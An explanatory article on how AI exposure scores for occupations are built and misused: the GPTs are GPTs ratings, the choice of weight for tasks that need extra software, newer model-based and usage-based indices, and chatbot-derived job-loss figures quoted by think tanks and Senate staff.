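People and GPT-4 both rated exposure. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest. GPT-4 rated every task using a slightly reworded version of the same instructions.

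*GPTs are GPTs* is best known for estimating that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent at least half. The 19 per cent figure counts E2 tasks at half credit. It falls to 3 per cent if they get no credit and rises to 49 per cent if they get full credit. In the version published in *Science* in 2024, the range was 1.8 per cent to just over 46 per cent.

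By the human ratings, 47 per cent of all tasks are exposed if E2 counts in full. The match with the Oxford figure is a coincidence. This is a share of tasks that could go faster, which may mean more output from the same people. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one, and they gave no dates. They also found that better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, the opposite of the pattern the White House found in the Oxford scores in 2016.

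### The weight on software that nobody has built

Take an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0. Its score is

score = (E1 tasks + w × E2 tasks) / all tasks

where w is the credit for a task that would need extra software. If w is 0 the score is 0.20, if w is one half it is 0.45, and if w is 1 it is 0.70. An analyst who counts occupations above 0.5 as exposed will include this one only if w is more than 0.6. The job and the technology are the same in all three cases.

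Eloundou and colleagues mostly used one half, reasoning that building the extra tools takes more investment. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) calculated in November how much depends on that choice. At MIT, they built a new index from the ratings of seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. They gave the models news reports and research abstracts about AI, along with facts about working conditions in the occupation, then had them split each task into steps and label it by whichever step takes up most of the time. In a second version, they weighted the models so that the combined ratings came closer to what people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do.

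The table shows how many million Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 scores | New index | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 scores, the exposed share of the workforce ranges from about 4 to about 57 per cent. (The middle row is 28 per cent, more than the 19 per cent above, probably because the MIT team used GPT-4's ratings instead of the human ones.) At low weights, more workers count as exposed under the new index than under the old one, and at high weights fewer do.

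This happens because GPT-4 in 2023 put 41 per cent of tasks in E2 or E3, while the new models put between 12 and 24 per cent there. Six of the seven new models labelled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did. Most of the gap between the two indexes therefore comes from tasks that would need software, and its size and direction depend on the weight given to those tasks. Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a normative choice that no data can settle.

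E2 tasks are those a language model can speed up only with additional software. For a stated year, the weight given to them is partly a forecast of how much of that software will exist by then, which people can check. Some of it already exists. For example, a task that needed up-to-date facts from the internet was rated E2 in 2023, and ordinary chatbots now look such facts up. But the scores don't state a year, so they can't be checked this way, and the right weight depends on the user. A ministry setting next year's training budget would want a low weight, while a ministry redesigning schools would want a high one.

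The ranking of occupations, which was the more robust part of the Oxford study, also depends on the weight. The fitted index and the 2023 scores rank occupations in nearly the same order when the weight is one half (a rank correlation of 0.92), but the correlation drops to 0.54 when the weight is zero.

### Does evidence improve the ratings?

Six months earlier, the same three researchers had argued in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) that nobody should use a language model's unsupported opinion as a policy statistic. They found that raising a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 changed the label for more than 20 per cent of tasks. When they gave the models news and research to draw on, the label changed for fewer than 1.6 per cent.

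More consistent labels are not necessarily more accurate. Models given the same few articles will tend to repeat their answers, and business and technology reporters write far more about offices than about building sites. The researchers therefore asked five people to choose between the old and new labels for 200 tasks on which evidence had changed the label. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70 per cent of cases. All five were members of the research group, some had co-written the paper, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

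The November paper gives the idea less support. Without the evidence, the models distinguished tasks that people use Claude for from tasks that they don't with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.77 for the 2023 scores. With the evidence, the AUC was 0.80. The evidence mainly lowered the exposure scores. It did bring the scores for whole occupations closer to observed use, but the models received the articles, the working conditions and the step-by-step instructions together, so nobody knows which of the three caused the improvement. There is a good case for ratings with a date and a written reason, which a reader can inspect, but it is still unclear whether news articles make the ratings more accurate.

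### Counting what people already do with AI

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure based on use rather than opinions. A task counts if it is feasible according to the 2023 scores and appears at least 100 times in work-related traffic on Claude. They gave full weight to tasks that users hand over completely and half weight to tasks that users do with Claude's help, then took an average weighted by the time each task takes.

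Actual use fell well short of possible use. In computer and mathematical jobs, the 2023 scores imply that language models could speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 per cent. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no coverage.

Official growth projections for the decade to 2034 were 0.6 points lower for occupations with 10 points more coverage, while the 2023 scores alone showed no such link. This is mild support at best, because the two economists themselves note that official projections have added little beyond extending past trends.

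Scores based on observed use show how customers use a model instead of estimating what it can do. Low use can mean that the model fails at the task, that employers are slow to adopt it, or that workers use another tool, as lawyers with specialist legal software do. The measure also depends on the older ratings, so a task that GPT-4 rated unexposed in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it.

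Claude's users mostly do office and technical work, which affects who looks exposed. On the 2023 scores, 4.7 per cent of the lowest-paid fifth of American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. On the MIT index fitted to Claude use, only 0.5 per cent are, while the share in the highest-paid fifth rises from 34 to 38 per cent. A retraining scheme that relied on the fitted index would send more of its money to the better paid. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do.

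Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a third approach, testing people on work tasks modelled on O*NET under controlled conditions. These experiments can measure the time saved, but they are slow and expensive, so it would be hard to run them for all 19,000 O*NET tasks.

### Guesswork and cut-offs

The newer scores improve on the Oxford group's because they come from thousands of judgements on a much clearer question, so one careless label no longer affects the results for hundreds of other jobs.

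The raters still didn't know the work they were rating. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their raters came from a narrow range of occupations and usually couldn't see which job an activity belonged to. O*NET uses the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" both for casino cashiers, who cash cheques across a counter, and for online merchants, who email customers to confirm an order, so a single rating cannot be right for both.

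GPT-4's ratings are a weak check on the human ones. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81 per cent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. But each put only about 15 per cent of tasks in that category, so two raters labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when E2 counted in full.

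*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a later column from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, reports a study by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico in which exposure scores changed substantially depending on which language model did the rating. The column advises policymakers that the scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture."

Frey and Osborne used one cut-off, at 0.7. The new method uses two cut-offs and a weight, all set at one half. A model must at least halve the time a task takes for the task to count as exposed, an occupation must have at least half its tasks exposed, and tasks that need additional software built on the model count for half. Eloundou and colleagues call the task cut-off "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it partly because raters would find it easy to apply. It can produce odd results. If a model cut the time for all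 ten tasks in a job by 45 per cent, the job would score 0. If it cut the time for five of them by 50 per cent and did nothing for the others, the job would score 0.5, although the first job would have changed more.

"GPTs are GPTs" reported a range, which Frey and Osborne had not, and published its instructions and ratings, so the MIT team could recalculate the totals at five different weights. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the rating, because it used an early version of GPT-4, a private model. That problem doesn't apply to ratings made with the seven open-weight models.

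### Quality that the recipient would not question

The equal-quality condition is the closest the method comes to testing reliability, and the Oxford scores had nothing like it. Eloundou and colleagues define equal quality as work whose recipient "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". This test is sensible for a holiday rota but poor for a contract, where the client may not notice a faulty clause for years. The condition also describes a typical result, so a system that fails once in 50 attempts can get the same label as one that fails once in 5,000.

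Checking time can also decide the label. Suppose a legal memo takes four hours by hand, or one hour with a model plus an hour and a half for the lawyer to check the citations. Using the model saves less than half the time, so the task is unexposed. A rater who forgets the checking sees a saving of three hours out of four and marks it E1. The instructions don't cover checking, though Eloundou and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that these models' value to lawyers depends on whether lawyers can trust the output without going back to the originals.

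The E2 category mixes tasks that need additional software with tasks that need human control. One example given to raters is an allergist prescribing medicine, which they are told to mark E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a person must use judgement and make the final decision. No software would remove that need. The MIT team's 2026 instructions have the same problem, since they place work with strict compliance rules or high demands for assurance in E2. When E2 has a weight of 1, such tasks count as fully exposed. The weight therefore implicitly sets how much the seriousness of mistakes and the need for accountability lower a task's score.

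The 2023 scores rate authorising drug refills as directly exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude used for this task, but they still thought the rating was correct in theory.

### Scores from 2023 in the world of 2026

Raters in 2023 had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. In November 2026, Yu (2026) used the resulting GPT-4 scores in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* to compare AI exposure with working conditions, noting that the scores do not measure deployment or job loss. Anthropic's measure of actual use also depends on these scores.

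AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023. For their 2026 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues told the models to assume an AI agent that plans its own steps, browses the web and works in ordinary office software through the worker's accounts. Some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 therefore moved to E1. A three-year-old rating of what software can do for an analyst is thus hard to defend.

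The fitted MIT index raised some older scores and lowered others. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Some of the change comes from new technology and some from different instructions, and the scores don't separate the two. The MIT team responds by re-rating tasks over time. To keep the cost down, its system reassesses a task only when newer articles displace the ones it used before, and it saves each dated release so that others can compare them.

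### From the IMF to Westminster

The most quoted official figure of this period comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated in January 2024 that almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, were exposed to AI. They used an older index than the E0 to E3 method, one that links AI applications to the abilities a job requires. They added a second measure, complementarity, for jobs whose setting makes it likely that people will stay in charge and use AI to help them. About half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies were in this group.

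The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* of January 2026 uses the IMF approach. It puts 70 per cent of British workers in exposed occupations, a figure that Avado, a training company, traces to the IMF. Officials kept the caveats, distinguishing between the two kinds of exposed job and warning that the indices "have not been extensively validated against real-world outcomes".

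In June the British branch of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA UK) held a briefing on AI and work. CPA UK's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) opens by calling the subject a priority "because 70% of the UK workforce have AI exposed roles", before explaining what "exposed" means.

### When the chatbot makes the estimate

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of the tasks of British public-sector workers and save a fifth of their time, or a sixth if professions already short of staff were left out. A sixth of the £240 billion wage bill is £40 billion, close to the institute's estimated saving of £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after costs. The estimated financial saving therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate of time saved.

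According to 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, that estimate rested largely on GPT-4's output. In the full paper, the Tony Blair Institute wrote of research that uses ChatGPT "as a form of the wisdom of the crowd", because the model had learned from so much human writing. The comparison is a bad one because crowds guess well when their members make different mistakes that cancel out, and 20,000 answers from one model all come from the same guesser. The text the model learned from also includes a decade of articles about robots taking half of all jobs.

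On the day of publication, *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024), an article on the website Civil Service World, reported the time savings as job losses. It said the plan would eliminate 1.15 million jobs "over the course of two parliaments", or about ten years, but later gave the period as two decades. The institute had presented cutting staff as one option and spending the savings on more frontline workers as another.

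According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, the British government's later target of £45 billion in savings from technology came from a different source. Officials reached the figure by scaling up an internal analysis of central government, the health service and the police.

American Senate staff were more open about using a chatbot but less careful with the overall figure. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) is a report by the staff of Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions (HELP). They asked ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. The resulting estimate was that nearly 100 million American jobs, close to two-thirds of the total, could be lost within ten years.

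The Senate staff's table gives exact figures for the projected losses, including 3,310,372 jobs in fast food and at food counters, or 89 per cent of that occupation. Eloundou and colleagues had found no exposed tasks for dishwashers or short-order cooks. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the staff asked about robots as well as language models. But the staff inferred the number of jobs employers would cut from the tasks a machine could perform, which Frey and Osborne had declined to do, and they set a deadline for the losses.

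The report's remedies also differ from those of the 2010s reports, most of which recommended training. It proposes a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots, and seats for workers on company boards.

The staff did warn that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", but these caveats appear a page below a title that includes "Nearly 100 Million". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office led with the 100 million in *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. Axios also put the figure in its headline, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025), although the story says near the top that the analysis was "ChatGPT-based". The Tony Blair Institute's summary of its own report doesn't mention that a chatbot was involved.
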